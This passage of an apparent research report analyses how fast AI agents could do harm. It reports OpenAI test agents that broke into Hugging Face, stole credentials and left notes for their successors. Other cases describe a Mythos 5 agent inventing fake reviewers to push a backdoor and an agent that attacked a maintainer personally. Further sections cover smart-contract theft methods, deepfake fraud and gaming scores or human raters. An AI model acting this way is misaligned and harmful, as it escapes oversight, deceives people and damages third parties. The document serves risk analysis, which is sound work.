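Coordinating hundreds of agents caused problems. By the evening of 9 July, the message list had reached 14 megabytes, so agents began creating separate mailboxes to avoid reading all of it. At least two agents seem to have invented this independently, and the first mailbox never received a message. Agents also developed rules for asking others to wait or to veto a plan. These often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically.

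By the end of 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

### Work that outlasted the agents

An agent's knowledge normally disappears when its run ends, but the board let agents pass it on. When PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget, it sent its successor a file of findings, so the successor could skip checks that the first agent had already made. The file also contained the mistaken belief about the scorer, which the successor then spent days trying to get round.

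Notes also protected agents from technical failures. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's environment, which wiped its recent memory. Agents began to save their notes on the board so that they could resume their work after a reset.

Shared credentials are probably the main reason the attack survived the loss of its coordinators. About 23 hours after the mass shutdown, agents used access that others had already obtained to copy Hugging Face's source code. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator logins for OpenAI's package store. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key and the code for using it in files the first group had left behind, and regained administrator access.

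Deleting the notes may not help for long. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, two days before the main one began. Agents were leaving messages in the new store within about 19 hours of the tests restarting. They had no notes from the old board, but the research model had been in training while earlier boards existed. OpenAI found that agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents became much more likely to do serious things such as share data they were supposed to keep to themselves. A time limit on each agent's run therefore does little to contain a group of agents if they can leave files for their successors, or if training teaches the next model the same habits.

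### What people noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. They replaced the store and fixed the flaw, but incident leaders didn't realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

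| Time (UTC) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Leave messages in the store and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices both |
| 26–27 June | Take administrator control of the store | OpenAI staff trace an alert to the test and let it run |
| 4–7 July | Overload the store | OpenAI replaces it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First request for help on the main board | |
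| 11 July, 04:38 | First internal files from Hugging Face | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command on a Hugging Face server | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | Hugging Face has cut off access |
| 16 July | Still active in OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Spread further through OpenAI's systems | OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
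| 20 July | | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

Hugging Face cut the agents off nearly 58 hours after they first read its internal files. The agents ran their first command on its servers more than eleven hours after that first leak, and a response in that time could have kept them from running anything there. According to noze, the company's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them or treated them as urgent enough. The attack also came on a weekend. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

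AI also helped the defenders. An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security warnings eventually flagged the break-in. To reconstruct what had happened, staff first tried commercial models from Anthropic, but the models refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. Staff then used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would normally take days.

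OpenAI took much longer to understand its own part in the attack. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack there had ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

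### What the agents gained

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They gained most of this access within a day of running the first command.

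The agents got much less customer data. Hugging Face says the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents could read one internal database, but network records rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or software. The agents proposed a change to its private source code, but it never became part of a product. noze points out that no independent investigator has confirmed these findings.

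The coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the machines running the test, but they found none. Nothing the agents took is known to have raised any test score.

The agents also did much less damage than they could have. One agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but decided not to do so. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agent sent destructive commands to the cloud systems only as simulations, which changed nothing. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but it can't undo the copying of its source code. The agents had administrator rights for nearly 40 hours, from late on Saturday until Monday afternoon. An attacker could have wiped or locked those systems in a small part of that time.

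## Money moved, lost or taken within a short window

What an agent can do with money in an hour depends mostly on whether it has to wait for a bank, an exchange or a blockchain, because they work at different speeds. An exchange can match a buyer with a seller in less than a millisecond, while a bank may take two days to decide whether to open an account. Even an intruder with administrator rights over a company's servers may be unable to pay itself from the company's bank account.

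### What sets the pace

Suppose an agent manages a small company's savings and sells $50,000 of US shares at 10:00 on a Tuesday. *Order execution*, when the exchange finds a buyer and fixes the price, takes a fraction of a second. *Settlement*, when the shares and the money change hands, normally happens the next business day. Moving the money from the broker to the company's bank can take another day. The company's profit or loss is fixed by 10:01 on Tuesday, but the company may not be able to use the proceeds to pay a supplier until Thursday.

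*Finality* is the point after which nobody can recall a payment without the recipient's consent. A cardholder can often dispute a charge for months. An instant bank transfer is usually final within seconds, and although the sender's bank can ask for the money back, the recipient may already have moved it. On a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, there is usually no bank to ask, and a theft is normally permanent within minutes unless the thief returns the money.

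Banks also cap how much an account can send per payment and per day. Suppose the caps are $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. An agent that controls one account can move $2,000, whether it sends the four payments in a second or over an afternoon. If it controls 500 accounts, it can move $1 million in a second. Both totals double if the window includes midnight, when the daily cap resets. A daily limit per account therefore leaves the agent with almost no advantage from speed, but it doesn't stop the agent from moving more money by using more accounts.

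The harder part is getting 500 accounts. Banks have to check the identity of anyone who opens one. If a check takes two days, an agent can apply for all 500 accounts at once and wait two days instead of 1,000, but that is still far too slow for a one-hour window. Stolen logins avoid the wait, if someone has already collected them. A bank can also limit the total that all its customers send to one new recipient, which would catch 500 accounts paying the same thief. (Persuading an employee to make the payment gets round many of these checks, but it requires influence over people.)

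### Knight Capital: $460 million in 45 minutes

Losing money can be much faster than stealing it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how software went wrong on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges received 212 small orders. It kept sending new orders for them long after it had bought or sold all the shares the customers wanted.

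In about 45 minutes, Knight's program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so it was often trading at prices its own orders had made worse.

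The causes went back years. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. On that server, the switch started the old code, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and so didn't stop.

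Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Staff didn't usually read emails of this type, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When technicians tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old code on those servers too.

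Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions eventually totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading after about one second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

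The fault was accidental, and no one trader gained the $460 million that Knight lost. The SEC says some other traders got better prices because of Knight's orders and others got worse ones. An agent that deliberately caused such a fault would profit only if it already held the right shares in its own account, where investigators could look for them. But an agent with permission to send a broker's orders could cause the same loss without such an account.

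### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, many firms' trading programs together helped produce one of the most volatile half-hours in US market history. These programs worked roughly as intended, unlike the single firm's program that ran out of control at Knight.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller could have arranged one large sale or managed the selling by hand, but it used a program. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

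High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of these contracts and then began to resell them, largely to each other. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, calls this a "hot-potato" effect. The reselling increased trading volume, and the selling program was set to sell more when volume rose. Under a 9% rule, the program would sell 900 contracts if the market traded 10,000 in a minute. If fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the count reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had appeared.

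According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the E-Mini price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the whole fall at 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By then, the market had less than 1% of the buy orders it had started the day with.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Hardly anyone could have worked out what was happening in that time, yet prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Trouble in individual shares lasted a little longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

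Researchers disagree about how much the fast traders were to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that they didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available contracts ahead of slower traders. In a later version of the paper, they find that the fast traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. These firms and slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so a sale of 75,000 was far more than they were willing to absorb. The data company Nanex argues that none of the seller's orders were for immediate sale, but other researchers found that about half were.

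The seller was trying to protect shares it already owned, not to profit from a crash. Profiting would have required cash on hand when prices hit bottom and the confidence to buy while others were selling, which takes more foresight than causing a crash. AI agents that run on the same model but manage different people's money might also react to a falling price in the same way, without communicating.

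Regulators responded with more automatic pauses. By October 2010, exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Such a pause gives people some time to react, however fast the programs trade.

### Beanstalk: a theft in one transaction

In April 2022, a thief took tens of millions of dollars from a project called Beanstalk in a single blockchain transaction. Beanstalk ran on *smart contracts*, blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code, usually without anyone's approval. Depositors could vote on changes to Beanstalk's code.

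The thief needed a huge deposit to win a vote, and borrowed it with a *flash loan*. A smart contract pays out a flash loan and takes it back within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the blockchain stays as it was, so the lender doesn't need collateral or the borrower's identity. Someone with almost no money can control a billion dollars this way, but only for the length of one transaction.

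Once an emergency proposal had been open for 24 hours, Beanstalk's rules allowed a two-thirds majority to pass it and carry it out immediately. New deposits counted towards a vote at once. The thief submitted a proposal and waited 24 hours. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), a paper on voting in projects like Beanstalk, the thief then borrowed about $1 billion, gained about 80% of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. These steps took more than 20 operations, all in one transaction.

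Ethereum, the blockchain involved, added a new batch of transactions about every 13 seconds at the time, so the execution was over almost as soon as it began. The preparation took at least 24 hours, which a faster thief could not have shortened, plus however long the thief needed to find the weakness and write the code. An agent with a one-hour episode could have stolen the money only if someone else had already submitted the proposal.

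The waiting period was supposed to give members time to examine proposals, but they couldn't see what this one would do because the thief hadn't yet published the code it would run. The delay also came before the vote rather than after it, so the thief could take the money as soon as the proposal passed.

*The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) described the danger two years earlier. Its researchers warned another project, Maker, that flash loans made this kind of attack easier. Within days, Maker switched on a 24-hour delay between a vote and its effects. The delay gives people time to notice a hostile vote and respond, whereas Beanstalk's developers could only pause the system after the money had gone.

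Taking control doesn't always require a flash loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that govern themselves by such votes, finds that many of these organisations have large token holders who could take control together. An agent with no tokens and only an hour would find it much harder to assemble such a coalition.

The headline loss was also much larger than the thief's gain. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports a total loss of $182 million, as estimated by the blockchain analysis company PeckShield. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), a statement from the development team, puts the theft of users' other assets at about $77 million, or 42% of that total. Much of the difference seems to have been Beanstalk's own currency, which was of little use to the thief after the attack wrecked the project. The developers destroyed what remained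 of that currency in the thief's contract and offered the thief a reward for returning 90% of the other assets.

### Testing agents on smart contracts

Smart contracts suit an agent unusually well. Their code is often public, anyone can see how much money they hold, and they run at all hours. An agent can also study a copy of a contract for as long as it needs without alerting the owner.

In a research project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how much money agents could take from smart contracts. Their test, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that takes money. The researchers run the program only on the copy, so all the takings are simulated.

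| Test | Contracts | Robbed in simulation | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models together, all past thefts | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together, thefts after their training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Opus 4.5 alone, thefts after 1 June 2025 | 20 | 13 | $3.7 million |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, recent contracts with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

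The $550 million figure is the least informative, because models may have read about many of those thefts in training and the researchers chose only contracts they knew to be vulnerable. The later thefts are a fairer test, but a few large ones make up most of the total. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one contract and only about $200,000 from the other 12 it exploited.

That case shows why skill matters after an agent has found a flaw. GPT-5 also exploited the flaw but took only $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 looked for other pools of money with the same weakness and emptied those too.

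Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, worth well over a billion dollars if the currency is Ether. A real thief might be able to borrow some of this through a flash loan, but not in every case. An agent counted as successful if it ended with at least 0.1 units more than it started with.

The search through recent contracts comes closest to what a thief would face. Running GPT-5 once on each of the 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in total, for a profit of $218. If every run took the full hour, a single agent would need 119 days to search all the contracts, while 2,849 agents working in parallel would need one hour to make the same profit.

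Timing also affected how much money a flaw could yield. One flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000. A flaw can lose all its value within a week, so whoever searches most often has an advantage.

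These sums probably understate what current agents can do. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about two-thirds over a few generations of Claude models. If the whole search became that much cheaper, the same two flaws would yield a profit of over $2,000. But defenders can run the same search before they publish a contract, and they have more reason to pay for it when the contract will hold a lot of money.

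EVMbench, another test, has 120 flaws from 40 collections of code. In separate tasks, an agent has to report the flaws, repair them, or use them to take money on a local copy of Ethereum. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites the original study's conclusion, based on 14 combinations of models and tools, that finding flaws is the main difficulty. The search of recent contracts fits this, since nearly all of its cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing.

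### Bangladesh Bank: a year of preparation

Stealing money quickly is much harder through ordinary banks. In February 2016, hackers tried to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank, and the United States later charged a North Korean programmer in connection with the theft. The hackers had already been in the bank's network for about a year. Accomplices had opened accounts under false names at a bank in Manila in May 2015 and left them almost untouched for nine months.

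On the night of Thursday 4 February, the hackers sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept some of its money. They couldn't make the money move faster, so they chose a date when people would be slow to respond. The weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, New York was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a public holiday in Manila.

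The New York bank carried out only five of the orders, worth $101 million. It held back the other 30, partly because the address of the Manila branch contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list in connection with an unrelated company. Of the $101 million, $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a bank noticed a spelling mistake in the recipient's name. The remaining $81 million, less than 9% of what the thieves had asked for, reached Manila, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

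An agent could have written all 35 orders in a few minutes and would probably have spelled the names correctly. It might also have learned how the bank's payment system worked in days instead of months. But it couldn't have opened the Manila accounts in an hour or persuaded casinos to process the cash that quickly. The checks that saved most of the money depended partly on luck, though. With a different street name, the hackers might have got several times as much.

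### What the money is worth before the window closes

An agent that cares only about the current episode has to use stolen money before the episode ends. Computing power is the obvious purchase. Opus 4.7 cost $18 an hour while rebuilding gotree, and at that rate $1,800 would pay for 100 agents for an hour. But the agent needs an account with a provider that will accept the money, and a new customer may get only a small allowance at first. Stolen cryptocurrency is especially hard to use, because exchanges that convert it into ordinary money usually check identities and may freeze the funds.

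An agent that can already start subagents at its operator's expense gains little from buying more. A small sum could matter more to an agent that is about to run out of budget, like the one that started the message board before the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI had set that agent's budget, and the agent could not have paid to increase it. Instead, it would have had to pay for a copy of a similar model elsewhere and pass on its notes.

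Someone hired on an online work platform may accept a small task within minutes and make a phone call or photograph a building within the hour. Jobs that require skill, travel or trust take longer, and offering ten times the usual price may make a sensible person suspicious.

An agent can benefit from money it never spends, though, if the money counts towards its score. In SCONE-bench, for example, the agent succeeds when its balance goes up, and the test ends there. Suppose a company scores a trading agent each day on the value of its account at 4 p.m. At 3:59, the agent could push up the price of a share it owns and get a high score. Settlement and finality would hardly matter to this agent, because its score would already be recorded if the price fell back the next morning or the exchange cancelled the trades.

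The company could score the agent only after its trades have settled and nobody can reverse them. That would remove the reward for a gain that lasts one minute, but it would also lengthen the incentivised episode from a day to several days, so training would push the agent to plan further ahead.

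## Influence over people within a single conversation or a single day

An agent that can't get money out of a company's bank account may be able to get an employee to send it. However, people read, think and reply at much the same pace whoever is writing to them, and some won't answer until the next day. A faster model can do little to shorten these delays, but an agent can talk to many people at once.

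### A thousand conversations in ten minutes

Suppose an agent has a ten-minute conversation with each of 1,000 people. If it holds the conversations one after another, they take about 167 hours, or almost a week without a break, but if the agent and its copies hold them all at once, they take ten minutes.

This assumes everyone is free and willing to talk. If only one person in 20 answers straight away, the agent has to contact 20,000 people to have 1,000 conversations. Messaging services often limit how many strangers a new account can write to, so the agent may run out of accounts before it reaches that many people. It also can't make anyone answer sooner, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

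### What one conversation can change

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far. The researchers, several of them at AISI, paid 6,923 people on an online survey site to take part. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

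Most groups of human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points out of 100) |
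|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer the newest models.

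The length and speed of replies mattered even within a single conversation. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. They changed length and speed together, so it's hard to say which mattered more. They also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which a fraudster could use to make up some of the difference.

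Reading speed limits this advantage. At 240 words a minute, reading 294 words takes about 74 seconds. The debaters supplied about 34 words a minute, so an AI can deliver roughly seven times as much before outpacing the reader. Models at ordinary speed already write about ten times as fast as people read, so a faster chip would probably not make them more persuasive.

An agent can use the time between its replies to hold other conversations. In these experiments, each exchange with the AI took a little over two minutes. A model that generates 53 tokens a second needs about seven seconds to write 294 words. One agent answering people in turn could therefore keep about 17 conversations going, and 60 agents could handle 1,000.

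The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, also linked the number of checkable claims to how far people changed their minds. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied. An agent that ignores accuracy can therefore skip finding facts that support its case.

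Another of the experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. At the AI's rate, 1,000 simultaneous conversations would raise an extra £213 in about ten minutes. That is far less than the thefts from banks and smart contracts, though each participant could give at most £1.

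### How long the change lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

An older experiment is often cited as evidence that AI can change beliefs durably. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that they had asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. People who then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, for a little over eight minutes on average, became about 20% less confident in it, and the effect was just as large two months later. This doesn't contradict the newer result, because two months is much less than ten, and a belief about whether something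 happened may also be more stable than an opinion on a policy.

When an agent has only a day to work, its influence over a person has to last only until that person acts. An employee who approves a payment at 11:00 and has doubts at 11:30 may be too late to stop it.

### Deceiving someone who holds authority

An agent can gain far more from one person who can authorise a payment or hand over a password than from changing a stranger's mind about a policy, which gives it no control over anything. It may not even need a good argument if it can impersonate someone its target already obeys.

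In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and the doubts went away. Criminals had faked everyone else on the call using public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

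According to the Hong Kong police, the criminals had recorded the fake video in advance, and its figures hardly interacted with the employee. An agent that could answer questions in the finance chief's voice would be more convincing. It could also learn who reports to whom, write the script and prepare the voices much faster than a person. It would still need bank accounts to receive the money, but once those were ready, the call and the transfers would take no more than an afternoon.

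The agent could also call many companies on the same morning. If each call had a 1% chance of success and the calls were independent, 500 calls would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Calling 500 employees of the same company would work less well, because the first one to report the call could warn the rest, and separate companies don't usually warn each other that quickly.

A simple defence is for the employee to hang up and ring the finance chief on a number the company already has. This takes a couple of minutes, and an agent can't get round it by being faster or more eloquent. It would have to gain control of the phone line or persuade the employee not to call, perhaps by insisting that the matter is secret and urgent.

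### Setting off a crowd

Some announcements make thousands of people act within minutes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US shares in the S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in value, partly because automated traders react to headlines. Prices recovered within minutes, after the agency's staff and the White House denied the story.

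One of the agency's reporters said that colleagues had received a convincing phishing email less than an hour before the false post. So the attack may have taken only about an hour from the email to the fall in share prices, plus the time spent preparing the email. An agent could write one sentence about an explosion as quickly as anyone. The hard part would be getting access to an account that nearly two million followers trusted, because the same sentence from an unknown account would probably have had no effect.

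A crowd can do more lasting damage if its fears are justified. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of investments and wanted to raise new capital. Investors urged the start-ups they had funded to withdraw their money, and the advice spread through private chats and social media. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed the bank that morning.

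Each of these customers had good reason to withdraw early without being deceived, because the bank's loss was real and more than 90% of the money was uninsured. An agent that spread a false rumour about a sound bank might only provoke a quick denial, as the hackers did in 2013.

An agent could speed up the start of a run on a weak bank. Suppose the number of worried customers doubles every 15 minutes as they tell each other. Going from one customer to about 1,000 takes ten doublings, or two and a half hours. An agent that begins with 1,000 simultaneous conversations could skip those hours. But it wouldn't end up with the deposits, and it couldn't easily stop the run once it began. Starting a run is therefore mostly a way to do damage. An agent could profit only by betting against the bank beforehand or by credibly threatening to start a run.

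### The maintainer who refused

The software developer whom Mythos 5 tried to manipulate in AISI's July 2026 tests also had authority, in his case over a piece of software. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the tests to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and traces most of them to a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. It wrongly concluded that it could get in through an open-source project unrelated to the test. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. One fake account claimed to have checked the code and found it safe, and another thanked the first for its independent review.

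A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer, who refused the change. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

The agent's attempt to backdoor a real open-source project during a UK safety test took 34.5 hours, according to an AISI timeline in The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The agent could invent a person in seconds, but it had to wait for a real person to read its messages and respond. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that it produced three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody objected to it. Writing faster would have done little to shorten the exchange, and the slow pace also gave a bystander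 time to examine the code.

AISI staff learned of the attack on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, when a security system flagged unusual traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer could not stop the agent and could only keep saying no to it.

The conditions were unusual. Besides switching off the safeguards, AISI had allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the instructions also mistakenly said the intended route was off limits. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

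Models also differ in how readily they do this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so 0–13% of the time. Mythos 5's description of the situation isn't a reliable guide to what it will do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

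Agents have used intimidation as well as deception. Anthropic describes an OpenClaw agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. An agent can write such an attack in a minute. The pressure it puts on its target depends on who reads it and whether they believe it.

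### Two years of trust in XZ Utils

Someone using the name Jia Tan had already succeeded in a similar attack, but it took more than two years. The target was XZ Utils, a file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Jia Tan began sending in useful changes in late 2021. In spring 2022, several accounts, probably fake, complained that the project's only maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, was too slow and should share the work. He gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to approve changes and publish new versions.

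In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later because logins were taking half a second too long. By then the malicious version had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but few computers in everyday use.

An agent might do much of the technical work in days or even hours, including learning the code, writing useful changes, designing the backdoor and inventing fake users to complain. The fake users would be the easiest part, as the Mythos 5 agent showed.

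The agent would still need time to build the maintainer's trust, because he trusted Jia Tan partly for having been helpful for so long. A newcomer who delivered two years of good work in one afternoon would only make him suspicious. The agent also couldn't make the organisations that distribute Linux adopt a new version sooner, and they hadn't widely done so five weeks after the release. Parallel work helps only with a long campaign. An agent could befriend 1,000 maintainers as easily as one and might have authority over several projects two years later, but it would have almost no authority after the first day.

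An agent with little time would do better to exploit trust that someone else has built. The criminals in the Arup case used a finance chief's face, and the hackers in 2013 used a news agency's account. An agent that stole an established maintainer's password wouldn't need fake reviewers. It would only have to avoid attention until the new version of the software reached its target, though that could still take weeks.

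### Paid volunteers and costly decisions

Experiments with paid volunteers may make AI look more influential than it would be over decisions that matter. The researchers paid participants to have a conversation, but someone who gets an unexpected message from a stranger can delete it. A bad decision also had almost no consequences for the participants, while an employee who sends the company's money to a thief may lose their job.

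Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They add that AI may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. They also cite their earlier finding that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do. The donation experiment partly addresses this last concern because the money was real, but giving away some of an unexpected £1 is an easy decision.

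The size of these effects doesn't carry over to fraud. A 13-point shift in a rating gives no reason to expect that 13% of finance employees would make a fraudulent payment. But the experiments measure the average effect across all participants, while a fraudster may need to persuade only the most trusting person out of 500, so a very small chance of success per conversation can be enough.

The Arup and Silicon Valley Bank cases show that people can make very expensive decisions within hours. They are poor evidence of how often an attempt works, because few people hear about fraudulent calls that fail or rumours that nobody believes. None of the people in those cases was dealing with an autonomous agent. In the one detailed case where an agent tried to win over a real person with something to lose, the person refused.

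The objection is weakest for people whose job is to judge an AI's work. Much as in the experiments, people paid to rate a model's answers have agreed to read what it writes, often have only a few minutes, and lose little if they are wrong. A reward-seeking agent wouldn't have to find these people or win their trust, and it would need to change their opinion only until they entered a score. Developers can have several people rate each answer, but this may not help much if they all read the same persuasive text and none has time to check whether it's true.

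## Kinds of power that take weeks, months or years

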